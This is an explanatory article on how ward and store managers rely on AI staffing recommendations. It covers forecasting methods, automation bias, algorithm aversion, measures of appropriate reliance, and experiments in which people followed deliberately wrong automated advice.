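# How supervisors rely on AI staffing recommendations: automation bias, under-reliance and training for calibrated trust

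## Staffing recommendations and the decision a supervisor makes with them

A staffing recommendation is a software proposal, based on a forecast of upcoming work, for how many people or which people should work a given shift or station. A supervisor, such as a ward, store or warehouse manager, then accepts the recommendation or overrides it (changes or rejects it) and is responsible for the result.

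Staffing tools range from fixed formulas to products that forecast demand. Four in five acute hospitals in the English National Health Service use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, according to *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements* (Griffiths, Saville and colleagues, 2020). It involves no machine learning. The nurse in charge sorts patients into five groups by how much care they need, and a fixed multiplier turns each group into a number of staff. Newer products add a forecast. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (2026), an interview study of German companies, describes a shift-planning product that predicts demand from past peaks, seasons and local events, then builds schedules around qualifications, preferences and labour law. The study also notes that the label "AI" helps to sell such products. Workday's *Concept: Labor Demand Forecasting*,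 a 2026 user guide to the firm's business software, describes a similar sequence for sales, foot traffic and transaction volume.

Staffing here means setting the number of workers on a shift and their assignments. Hiring, ordering stock and setting prices are different decisions, but researchers have studied them far more often, and they are the nearest comparison where staffing studies are missing. Ordering is the closest of the three, because a shop that orders newspapers and a hospital that schedules nurses both choose a quantity before they know the demand. The title of *Nursevendor Problem* (Green, Savin and Savva, 2011) refers to this similarity. The paper's data, from a New York emergency department in 2008 and 2009, also show why hospitals might want a forecast, because the number of nurses scheduled was not significantly related to the number of patients present after adjustment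 for weekday and week.

### From forecast to schedule

In this example, the manager of a hospital ward with 22 nurses is planning next month's shifts. The steps below follow a prototype that Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues built for German wards and described in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). The figures for the shift are invented.

The software starts with two forecasts. The first covers the minutes of care that German staffing rules assign each patient per day, based on how much help the patient needs. A model trained on the ward's past totals predicts these minutes hour by hour for the next 30 days, and the software groups the hours into early, late and night shifts. The second forecast uses records of sick leave and other unplanned absence to estimate how many nurses will be absent.

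A rule then converts minutes of care into a number of nurses. The prototype uses a capacity of 480 minutes of care per nurse per shift. If the forecast for Thursday's late shift is 2,400 minutes, the ward needs five nurses. If the model also predicts one absence, the rota should list six, compared with seven in the manager's draft.

The software's optimiser then searches for a better schedule. It adds penalty points to the draft for every gap between planned and needed staff and for every breach of a scheduling rule, such as a sixth working day in a row. It tries changes to one nurse's shift at a time and proposes those that lower the penalty. The manager sees each proposal as a short line of advice, such as to give a named nurse Thursday off instead of the late shift to reduce overstaffing. She can accept or decline each one separately.

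The supervisor may have good reason to decline the recommendation. Perhaps one of the seven staff is in his first week on the ward, or a surgeon has mentioned that Thursday's operating list will run long. The main argument for keeping a person in the decision is that supervisors have such private information, meaning relevant facts that are missing from the model's data.

Other tools compute the number differently, and some add a safety margin. The model in *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions* (Yang, Feelders and Siebes, 2026) gives each intensive care patient a probability *p* of needing drugs to support blood pressure within 24 hours. After smoothing and rescaling, the probabilities add up to an expected demand μ = Σ*p*, with variance σ² = Σ*p*(1 − *p*), assuming patients deteriorate independently. The staffing requirement is μ + ζσ, rounded up, where ζ sets the size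 of the margin. For 30 patients with a probability of 0.2 each, μ is 6 and σ is about 2.2. At the paper's setting of ζ = 1.28, the unit needs nine staff, compared with six without the margin.

Whoever sets ζ decides how much understaffing to tolerate and how much to spend to prevent it. In simulations on real patient records, with no supervisor involved, the full method cut the average cumulative shortage over a day from 22.9 to 16.6 compared with planning for expected demand alone. Overstaffing rose from 26.4 to 46.3 and staffing cost from 19.9 to 23.4. A supervisor who sees only "nine" on the screen cannot tell how much of that number reflects expected demand and how much was added to guard against a shortage.

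### Where errors enter

A model trained on past shifts is most accurate on ordinary days. It is of little use when an infection closes the ward next door or a local festival fills the emergency department. Some products rely on users to adjust for such events. Workday, for example, lets them scale a forecast up or down for a season or a special event. Even without special events, much of the variation is hard to predict. In the New York emergency department, the weekday and the week accounted for 52.2% of the variation in patient numbers on day shifts and 32.6% on night shifts. When Green and colleagues added the patient count of the previous 24 hours, the figures rose to 67.5% and 50.5%, but a manager who writes a rota six weeks ahead does not have that count. A current machine learning model might do better than their regression, and a ward with planned admissions is probably steadier than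 an emergency department. Even so, a large error on a single shift does not necessarily mean the tool is faulty.

Staffing data can also be missing or wrong. Griffiths and colleagues, who studied 81 hospital units for a year, took patient counts from the hospitals' administrative systems in case the nurses in charge had left someone out. Partway through, they found that several units in one hospital had been reversing yes and no when answering the study's staffing questions, apparently because of a training mistake. They also had to add hours for patients who needed one-to-one supervision, because the Safer Nursing Care Tool does not count those patients directly.

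The conversion rule usually gets less scrutiny than it should because it looks like plain arithmetic. The prototype's rule treats all 480 minutes of an eight-hour shift as available for care. If breaks and other interruptions take 30 minutes, each nurse has only 450 minutes for care. Thursday's late shift, which needs 2,400 minutes of care, then requires 5.3 nurses, so five are too few even if the forecast was perfect. Rules that count patients have a similar weakness. According to *Patient Assignment and Prioritization for Multi-Stage Care with Reentrance* (2024), two nurses with the same number of patients can have very unequal workloads if one has most of the high-need cases.

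Measured multipliers also leave the staffing requirement uncertain. The handbook of the Safer Nursing Care Tool recommends at least 20 days of ratings to work out how many staff a unit should employ. Griffiths and colleagues found that 20 days of ratings gave a 95% confidence interval that was on average 2.9 full-time posts wide, and one post or narrower in only 3 of 86 units. At the same staffing relative to the tool's requirement, the odds that nurses reported enough staff for good care were 46% lower on surgical units than on other units, which suggests that one set of multipliers does not fit every ward. The researchers also cite a new tool that put the requirement for low-dependency wards at double the previous figure. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a 2020 review by the same group, reports that most tools aim to meet average demand, but the distribution of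 demand is skewed, so the average is a poor guide to the heaviest days.

Staffing recommendations can also leave out differences in skill. When every nurse counts as 480 minutes, a new graduate counts the same as a nurse with twenty years on the ward. Software can check formal qualifications, as the German product does with first-aid certificates and machine training, but certificates don't show how fast or how independently someone works. Planners also can't swap staff groups freely, because healthcare assistants need enough registered nurses to supervise them. Griffiths and colleagues warn against treating the two groups as interchangeable, even though a shortfall in either had similar effects in their data.

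### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is the supervisor's attitude towards the tool, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what she does with the recommendations, which researchers measure from her decisions. The two can differ. A ward manager who says she doubts the forecasts may still accept every proposed change on a Friday afternoon because she has no time to check them.

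A supervisor over-relies on a tool when she follows advice she should have rejected, and under-relies on it when she rejects advice she should have followed. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. Suppose the ward manager used to read the list of planned admissions before she fixed the rota, but stopped once the software arrived. She could then make two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as giving the nurse Thursday off when the admissions list shows six patients coming from surgery that evening. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, she might not check Saturday night because the tool gave no warning about it, and so miss that nobody on that shift is qualified to look after a patient on a ventilator.

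Algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, leads to under-reliance. It is most likely after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake. For example, a ward manager might copy last year's rota because she remembers that the forecast missed January's wave of influenza, even though the software has come closer to actual demand on most shifts since.

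Calibrated trust matches how reliable the tool is in each situation. A manager with calibrated trust will rely on the recommendation for an ordinary Tuesday in March but work out the staffing herself for Christmas week, because the model has few comparable days to learn from.

An override alone therefore doesn't show that a supervisor is averse to the algorithm. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), drawing on research into product demand forecasts, notes that human adjustments can improve accuracy when the algorithm's forecast is deficient or the person has important knowledge that it lacks. Declining a staffing recommendation can reflect either good judgment or aversion to the algorithm, and telling which requires knowing what the right staffing would have been.

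### Why supervisors learn slowly whether the tool is good

Supervisors on hospital wards learn only slowly from experience when to follow the software. In English data from Griffiths and colleagues, nurses in charge reported that necessary care had been left undone on 5% of shifts. The odds of such a report rose by 14% for each hour of registered-nurse time per patient per day that a unit fell below the tool's requirement. On a ward with 24 patients, a shortfall of one hour per patient per day amounts to one nurse fewer on each of the three shifts. This is a serious cut, but a 14% rise in the odds takes the share of shifts with care left undone only from 5% to about 5.7%, or one extra report in roughly 150 shifts. The share of shifts with enough staff for good care would fall from 78% to about 76%. Errors in the ratings may have made the link look weaker than it is, but a ward manager has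 to learn from the same imperfect reports, and from only one ward.

Staff also make shortages harder to see by coping with them. They skip breaks to finish their work, which is why the English researchers asked about missed breaks as well as missed care. In the New York department, managers filled gaps with agency nurses or overtime, so the number of nurses at work usually matched the rota. The effect of a bad recommendation may then appear weeks later, in the overtime bill.

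Even a clear outcome doesn't show the supervisor what would have happened if she had chosen differently. If she keeps the seventh nurse on Thursday and the shift goes smoothly, she can't tell whether she prevented a crisis or paid for a nurse she didn't need. A manager who adds someone every time the recommended number looks low will see a long run of calm shifts that seem to prove her right, and will never see the evidence that could change her mind. Her overrides may also deprive the developers of that evidence. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, a trade-press article that relays Business Insider's reporting, describes warehouse managers who kept adding staff hours against an algorithm's advice, and whose constant overrides seemed to get in the way of improving it.

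People can learn when the feedback is better. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that demand planners, who adjust forecasts of product sales, make fewer adjustments as the algorithm improves. They can compare each forecast with actual sales. It would help if hospitals could likewise compare forecast with actual care minutes, but this would test only the first step, the forecast. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment on product forecasts, found that better forecasts need not lead to better profits. In staffing, Griffiths and colleagues looked for a level above which extra nurses stopped making a difference to the reports and found none, so managers have no agreed right number to check the recommendation against.

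Understaffing and overstaffing also affect different people. Yang and colleagues penalise shortages more heavily because understaffing harms patients and the nurses who work the shift, while overstaffing in intensive care mainly wastes money. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* reports that understaffed shops lose sales and overstaffed ones pay wages for idle hours. Workers are also harmed when software keeps changing their hours to track demand, and Kwon (2024) argues in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence. A ward manager is likely to hear about a short shift from her own nurses the same evening, but she may learn about a surplus nurse only from a budget report, if at all. Her view of the tool will therefore be based more on the errors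 that people complain about.

Careful records do not always reveal that a staffing recommendation is too low. In the New York department, 7.3% of scheduled nurses were absent on average, and the rate was about 0.6 percentage points lower for each additional nurse on the rota. Nurses apparently stayed away more often when they expected a hard shift. Planning software that assumes a fixed absence rate ignores this effect of staffing on absence, so it recommends too few nurses, and absence rises. The manager enters the new rate and the software recalculates, until the assumed and observed rates agree. A manager who then checks the software's rate against her own records will find it correct, but *Nursevendor Problem* (Green, Savin and Savva, 2013), the published version of the study, shows mathematically that the ward is still understaffed. It puts the extra staffing cost at 2% to 3% for a department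 like the one observed. The absence figures come from a single department and show a correlation, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

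## How much reliance is right, and how it is measured

Supervisors rarely learn what the right staffing would have been, but an example shows how far a manager should follow a tool. Suppose the tool recommends 8 nurses for a late shift and the ward manager estimates 10. On past shifts, the tool's errors had a standard deviation (SD, a measure of their typical size) of 1 nurse, and the manager's had an SD of 2. The figures in this and the worked examples below are hypothetical.

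### The best weight on the tool's number

The manager can average the two numbers, with weight *w* on the tool's and 1 − *w* on her own. Assume that neither number is too high or too low on average, and that the errors are independent, so the tool's error on a given shift gives no clue to hers. If σₜ and σₘ are the SDs of the tool's and the manager's errors, the variance of the average's error is

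*w*²σₜ² + (1 − *w*)²σₘ²

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

*w* = σₘ² / (σₜ² + σₘ²)

In the example, *w* is 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, and the best estimate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.4 nurses. The SD of its error is about 0.9, slightly less than the tool's, so the manager's estimate helps a little even though it is much less accurate. To cover the 0.4, she might book a nurse for part of the shift.

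The right weight changes with the situation. If the tool's errors have an SD of 4 in Christmas week and the manager's still have an SD of 2, the weight on the tool falls to 4/20, or 0.2, and the best estimate rises to 9.6. A manager with calibrated trust would adjust by roughly this much without calculating it.

In practice, the two errors are often not independent, because a manager who works from the same admissions list as the software will tend to be wrong on the same shifts. If the errors have correlation ρ, the best weight on the tool becomes (σₘ² − ρσₜσₘ) / (σₜ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₜσₘ). At a correlation of 0.5, this weight equals 1 in the example, so the manager's estimate adds nothing and she should use the tool's number unchanged. Her judgment is therefore most useful when it draws on facts the tool lacks. It also helps if she writes down her estimate before seeing the tool's, because a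 number she forms afterwards may just repeat the recommendation.

### Two justified overrides

Averaging is the wrong approach when the manager has private information. Suppose she knows that late surgery will create work for two more nurses, and the model has no data on it. If the tool recommends 8 nurses, the right number is 8 + 2 = 10. If she settled on a weighted average of 8.4, she would be treating a known fact as a rough guess, and the ward could expect to be 1.6 nurses short. Experiments on private information test how well people make such corrections. In principle, the manager needs to know how likely the extra work is and whether the model already includes it. If the surgery has only a 50% chance of going ahead, the expected addition is one nurse. If the model already includes planned operations, adding two nurses counts them twice.

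An override can also be right when the manager has no extra information, because having too few nurses and having too many may not be equally bad. Suppose being one nurse short is three times as bad as having one too many. Adding a nurse is then worthwhile if the chance that the shift needs her is above 25%, because three times 25% equals the 75% chance that it doesn't. The manager should therefore staff to the 75th percentile of demand, which is about 8.7 nurses if demand is normally distributed around the tool's forecast of 8 with an SD of 1. This is the standard solution to the newspaper-ordering problem that gave the New York emergency department study its title.

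She has to choose a whole number of nurses, either 8 or 9. If a surplus nurse costs 1 unit and a missing nurse costs 3, the expected cost is 1.60 units with 8 nurses and 1.33 with 9. She should therefore override the recommendation, even if she agrees with the forecast, unless the software has already added a safety margin. With a margin setting of 1.28, the intensive care model's recommendation is set at roughly the 90th percentile, which would be right if a shortage cost nine times as much as a surplus.

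### Trust, attention and the busy supervisor

Managers seldom know the error rates the formula requires, so they have to go by how much they trust the tool. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviews how trust guides reliance, using examples from aircraft, ships and factories. In one, a cruise ship's crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

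In Lee and See's account, trust matters when people depend on something and cannot be sure of the outcome. Beliefs about the automation shape trust, which shapes what a person intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance if time and circumstances allow. These beliefs concern the tool's performance (how reliably it works), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Since a ward manager gets little evidence about performance, her trust may depend heavily on her beliefs about process and purpose, such as whether she thinks the hospital bought the software to improve care or to cut the wage bill. Colleagues' opinions also affect her trust, especially before she has used the tool.

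Besides calibration, the review describes two qualities of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the tool's capability changes. Suppose the right weight to give the tool is 0.8 on ordinary days and 0.2 at Christmas. A manager who gives it 0.5 on ordinary days and 0.45 at Christmas has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and times. A manager with high specificity might trust the forecast of care minutes but not the forecast of sick leave, or trust both in March but neither during an influenza outbreak.

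On this account, a supervisor who has no time to study how the software reached its recommendation will tend to accept it if she trusts the tool and reject it if she doesn't, whether or not the recommendation is sound. Lee and See add that people may fail to use automation they trust if they lack the time to switch it on, or if the effort outweighs the benefit. In staffing, the effect of time pressure probably depends on the software's default. A rushed supervisor may copy last week's rota if she has to open a separate program to get a recommendation, but may let the recommendation through if it takes effect unless she objects.

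Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) put more emphasis on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Researchers had usually studied complacency, meaning too little checking of automation, separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both sets of studies and proposed a single model to explain them. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention.

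On this account, a supervisor can make more errors on a busy day even if her trust has not changed. On a quiet Tuesday she compares the recommendation with the admissions list and notices that it is one nurse too low. On Friday two nurses are out sick and a patient's family is waiting to complain, so she approves the same mistake. A hospital could test this by putting deliberate errors in practice rotas on busy and quiet days and asking about trust each time. If her trust stayed the same but she caught fewer errors on busy days, the cause would more likely be attention than excessive trust. The cause matters because better information about the tool's accuracy would do little for a manager who has no time to use it. Both accounts come from research on automated systems in fields far from staffing, so these predictions about ward managers are inferences.

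### Measuring reliance from decisions

When the decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance with weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the recommendation:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

A manager who starts at 10, sees a recommendation of 8 and ends at 8.4 has a weight on advice of 0.8, which is the best value under the assumptions above. If she ends at 9, the value is 0.5. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the recommendation, and both estimates must be of the same quantity. For example, a manager might first forecast demand of 10 and then state how many nurses she will roster. If she combines her forecast with the tool's correctly and then staffs to the 75th percentile, she will roster 9. Her weight on advice will be 0.5, so she will appear to have underused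 the tool even though she used it correctly.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance in 2023 for decisions between two options, such as whether to take one nurse off a shift. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

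Suppose a manager drafts a rota for each of 100 shifts, sees the tool's recommendation and then makes a final decision. The only choice on each shift is whether to keep or remove the last nurse in the draft. The manager and the tool are both right on 45 shifts and both wrong on 5, so they agree on these 50 and the manager has no reason to change her mind. On 40 shifts only the tool is right, and she switches to its answer on 30. On the other 10 only the manager is right, and she keeps her own answer on 4. Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40.

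Her final decisions are right on 45 + 30 + 4 = 79 shifts. She would have been right on 55 without the tool and on 85 if she had accepted every recommendation. Her decisions with the tool are therefore right on 24 more shifts than her decisions without it, but on 6 fewer than the tool's own recommendations.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these shifts count as appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. The traditional approach measures whether the final decision was right. The appropriateness approach, from Schemmer and colleagues, excludes cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start. The dominance approach measures whether the tool's influence helped or harmed. The table applies each approach to the 100 shifts.

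| Manager's first decision | Tool | Final decision | Shifts | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
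| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The traditional approach counts the 5 shifts on which both were wrong as over-reliance, although the manager would have made the same mistake without the software. It also counts 45 shifts as appropriate reliance, although she may have ignored the tool completely on them. Leaving out these cases shows the tool's influence more clearly. Even then, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Schemmer and colleagues' framework defines appropriate reliance only where the person and the tool together outperform either one alone. The manager in the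 example does not meet this standard.

The two shares are most useful together. If a manager accepted a random 75% of the recommendations she disagreed with, her relative AI reliance would also be 0.75, but her relative self-reliance would be 0.25. The manager in the example has a relative self-reliance of 0.40, which suggests some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, but that figure is based on only 10 shifts, so the difference could easily be luck.

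These measures require a record of what people decided before they saw the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. Hospitals would not always have that record, but the manager's draft in the German nurse-scheduling prototype would supply it. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, often crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system, so the experiments' measures are more useful for staffing than their typical results.

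### Why override rates and trust scores are not enough

The manager in the example overrides the tool on 14 of the 100 shifts, 10 times wrongly and 4 times rightly. A second manager might also override it 14 times, but on all 10 shifts where the tool was wrong and her own answer was right, and on only 4 where the tool was right. She would then be right on 91 shifts. A third, whose 14 overrides all rejected good advice, would be right on only 71. Their override rates are identical, so a company cannot tell from the rate alone whether managers' trust matches the tool's reliability. Raees and Papangelis make the same objection to two common measures, the share of decisions that agree with the advice and the share that people change after seeing it.

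An overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead in a similar way, because any change that makes people accept more advice will raise the score if the advice is usually right. The manager in the example would go from 79 correct shifts to 85 by accepting everything, but her relative self-reliance would fall to zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment outside staffing in which adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

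Questionnaire answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their answers explained about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures under one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. They suggest that generally trusting people may also be better at adjusting their trust. A hospital that used such a scale to find careless supervisors could pick the wrong ones.

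Even an accurate trust score would not show whether a manager's trust is calibrated, because that depends partly on the tool. A rating of 6 out of 7 may be too high for one ward's software and too low for another's. People can also come to trust a tool because it usually agrees with them. To assess calibration, a hospital would need to know how accurate the tool is on different kinds of shift, such as ordinary weekdays and holidays, and whether the manager relies on it more where it is more accurate.

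### Wrong amount or wrong shifts

A manager can lose accuracy by following the tool too often, too rarely or on the wrong shifts. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up choosing the tool's answer. The manager in the example follows the tool in 36 of 50 disagreements, or 72%. The tool is right in 40 of them, so someone who could always tell which answer was right would follow it in 80% of disagreements.

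That person would be right on 95 shifts, all except the 5 on which both are wrong. Someone who followed the tool 72% of the time, but on the best shifts to do so, would be right on 91. The manager is right on 79. She falls 16 shifts short of the best possible result, 4 because she relies on the tool too little (reliance loss) and 12 because she relies on it on the wrong shifts (discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most that the pair could gain over the better of the two working alone. Here that gain is 10 shifts (95 − 85), so the losses are 0.4 and 1.2. Telling this manager to trust the tool more would address only the reliance loss, which is the smaller of the two.

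To get 95 shifts right, the manager would have had to know which answer was right, and the information available before a shift may not be good enough for that. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper limit and estimate a lower one by grouping similar cases. If nothing before the shift distinguishes good recommendations from bad ones, the best policy is to accept all of them and be right on 85 shifts. Fourteen overrides placed at random would give 76.6 correct shifts on average. The manager's 79 is slightly better, but still below the 85 she would have got by accepting every recommendation, because only 4 of her 14 overrides were right.

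Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments, none of them about staffing, and the distinction changed the interpretation of the results. In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. They followed it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better at this than they were that even perfect use of human judgment would have added very little, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

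Guo and colleagues measure losses by their consequences, which matters when shortages and surpluses have unequal costs. Suppose that in all 50 disagreements the tool recommends one nurse fewer than the manager's draft. Wrongly rejecting the recommendation leaves the ward with a surplus nurse, at a cost of 1, and wrongly accepting it leaves the ward one nurse short, at a cost of 3. The manager's 10 wrong rejections and 6 wrong acceptances cost 28 in total (10 + 18). Following the tool every time would cost 30, and keeping every draft would cost 40. The 5 shifts on which both are wrong add the same amount to each total. The manager would have been more accurate if she had always followed the tool, but her own decisions cost less. At these costs, an override is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of being right, and 4 of her 14 overrides (29%) were right.

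### What the measures assume

The design of a study can itself change how much people rely on a tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, give the example of a trial in which a Wisconsin judge saw a defendant's risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all cases consistently might ignore a score that appears in half of them, but use it if it appeared in every case. Raji and Liu model this possibility and two others. People may respond less as warnings become more frequent, because they can act on only so many, and they may respond less as they see more errors. The simulations, based on existing trial data, don't establish how large these effects are, but all three could occur in a ward trial. For example, if a manager has the budget for two agency nurses a week and the software recommends an extra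 nurse every day, she will reject most of the recommendations however much she trusts them.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) make the broader criticism that calibration makes sense only for decisions with a known right answer, stable goals and a fixed set of options. They reply directly to Guo and colleagues, whose method they say works only when the decision problem is already settled. In their example, a hiker follows a tool's correct advice about the shortest path, finds no shelter from a storm there, slips and is injured. The hiker needed a safe route instead, or perhaps should have waited for the fog to clear.

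Part of staffing is defined well enough to measure. A hospital can compare forecast care minutes with actual minutes, and it can set a cost for shortages and surpluses, even if people disagree about the figure. But a ward manager who expects a shortage may also be able to postpone an operation or move patients to another ward. If the screen only lets her accept or reject a recommended number of nurses, a study of her clicks won't record these decisions, which may matter more than the recommendation.

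Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that assumptions and doubts can disappear as a recommendation passes from one stage to the next, even when each person relies sensibly on the advice they receive. A forecast of "six to ten nurses, if the new clinic opens on time" might become "eight nurses" in the rota software and then a line in a budget that a senior manager approves. The argument is theoretical, and Hill gives no evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that a hospital should also check what information reached the person who signed off the rota.

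When no right answer is available, researchers can still test how stable a recommendation is. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) do this for large language models in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. They ask the model to choose between two options several times. They then reword the question without changing its meaning, add relevant detail and move to related situations. The more of these changes leave the recommendation the same, the broader the support they assign to it. In their evaluation, independent people also tended to agree more on recommendations with broader support, and the link was statistically significant for six of seven models.

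A hospital could adapt the idea by checking whether a recommended staffing level changes when it adds a minor detail about the patients. An unstable recommendation would deserve a closer look, but a stable one could still be wrong. For example, software that doesn't allow for nurses' breaks will recommend too few staff every time.

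## Experiments in which people follow wrong recommendations

A hospital's records rarely show which staffing recommendations were wrong, so researchers who study over-reliance give people advice that includes deliberate errors, and compare their accuracy with that of people who do the same task without advice. For example, if managers working alone identify 80% of understaffed shift plans, but managers whose software recommends those plans identify only 60%, the wrong advice has reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points.

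Some experiments compare right advice with wrong advice and have no group without advice. This exaggerates the harm of wrong advice, because right advice raises accuracy. For example, managers might notice 80% of understaffed shifts without advice, 95% when the software recommends enough nurses, and 60% when it recommends too few. The gap between right and wrong advice is then 35 points, but wrong advice caused only 20 of them.

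None of the experiments described here tested staffing recommendations. In the closest, people chose job applicants, which is also a personnel decision. The others come from flight simulators and medicine.

### Missed events and false prompts in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students used a simple flight simulator with or without a computer aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that appears to describe the same experiment, gives the details. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. For half of them, the aid announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes, but told them that the gauges and map were always right.

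The aid missed 6 of the session's 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or map in front of them showed the instructions were wrong. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

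The aid still improved performance overall. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.0 correct responses, compared with 71.9 for students without it. This gain of 11 outweighed a loss of about 6 on the 12 faulty events, so students with the aid got 88.7 of the 100 events right on average, compared with 83.7 for the others. According to the abstract of the published paper, students without the aid did better, but this apparently refers to the events that the aid missed.

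At these rates, such an aid would do more harm than good once about 20% of its prompts were wrong or missing, unless people became more careful. If each mistake on a faulty event did twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would already have been slightly better off without the aid. The same calculation applies to a hospital that buys staffing software, with its own figures for how often the software is wrong and how much harm an understaffed shift does.

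Excessive trust doesn't seem to explain the errors, because the students who used the aid underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it detected 81% of events, when it actually detected 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). However, they reported this feeling after the session, so some may have been explaining errors they already knew about.

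In a second experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. The second person in each pair helped to watch the gauges while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. Neither telling students that they must check every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made a significant difference. Students who learned about omission and commission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 out of 6 compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but they missed just as many events. If the result for pairs carries over to staffing, having a second manager sign off the rota may add little when that manager is as busy as the first.

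Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have justified doing so. Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signs that had been absent. A manager who says she checked a recommendation against the admissions list may likewise be sincere but mistaken, so a hospital would learn more from a log of the screens she opened than from her account.

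### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment produced much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating beside each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

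Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The inexperienced group was also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, quotes the researchers as saying that this group may have been more vulnerable because they were less confident in their own ratings.

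These figures show that wrong recommendations can badly mislead even specialists, but they don't show how often this happens in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The AI system was also simulated, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

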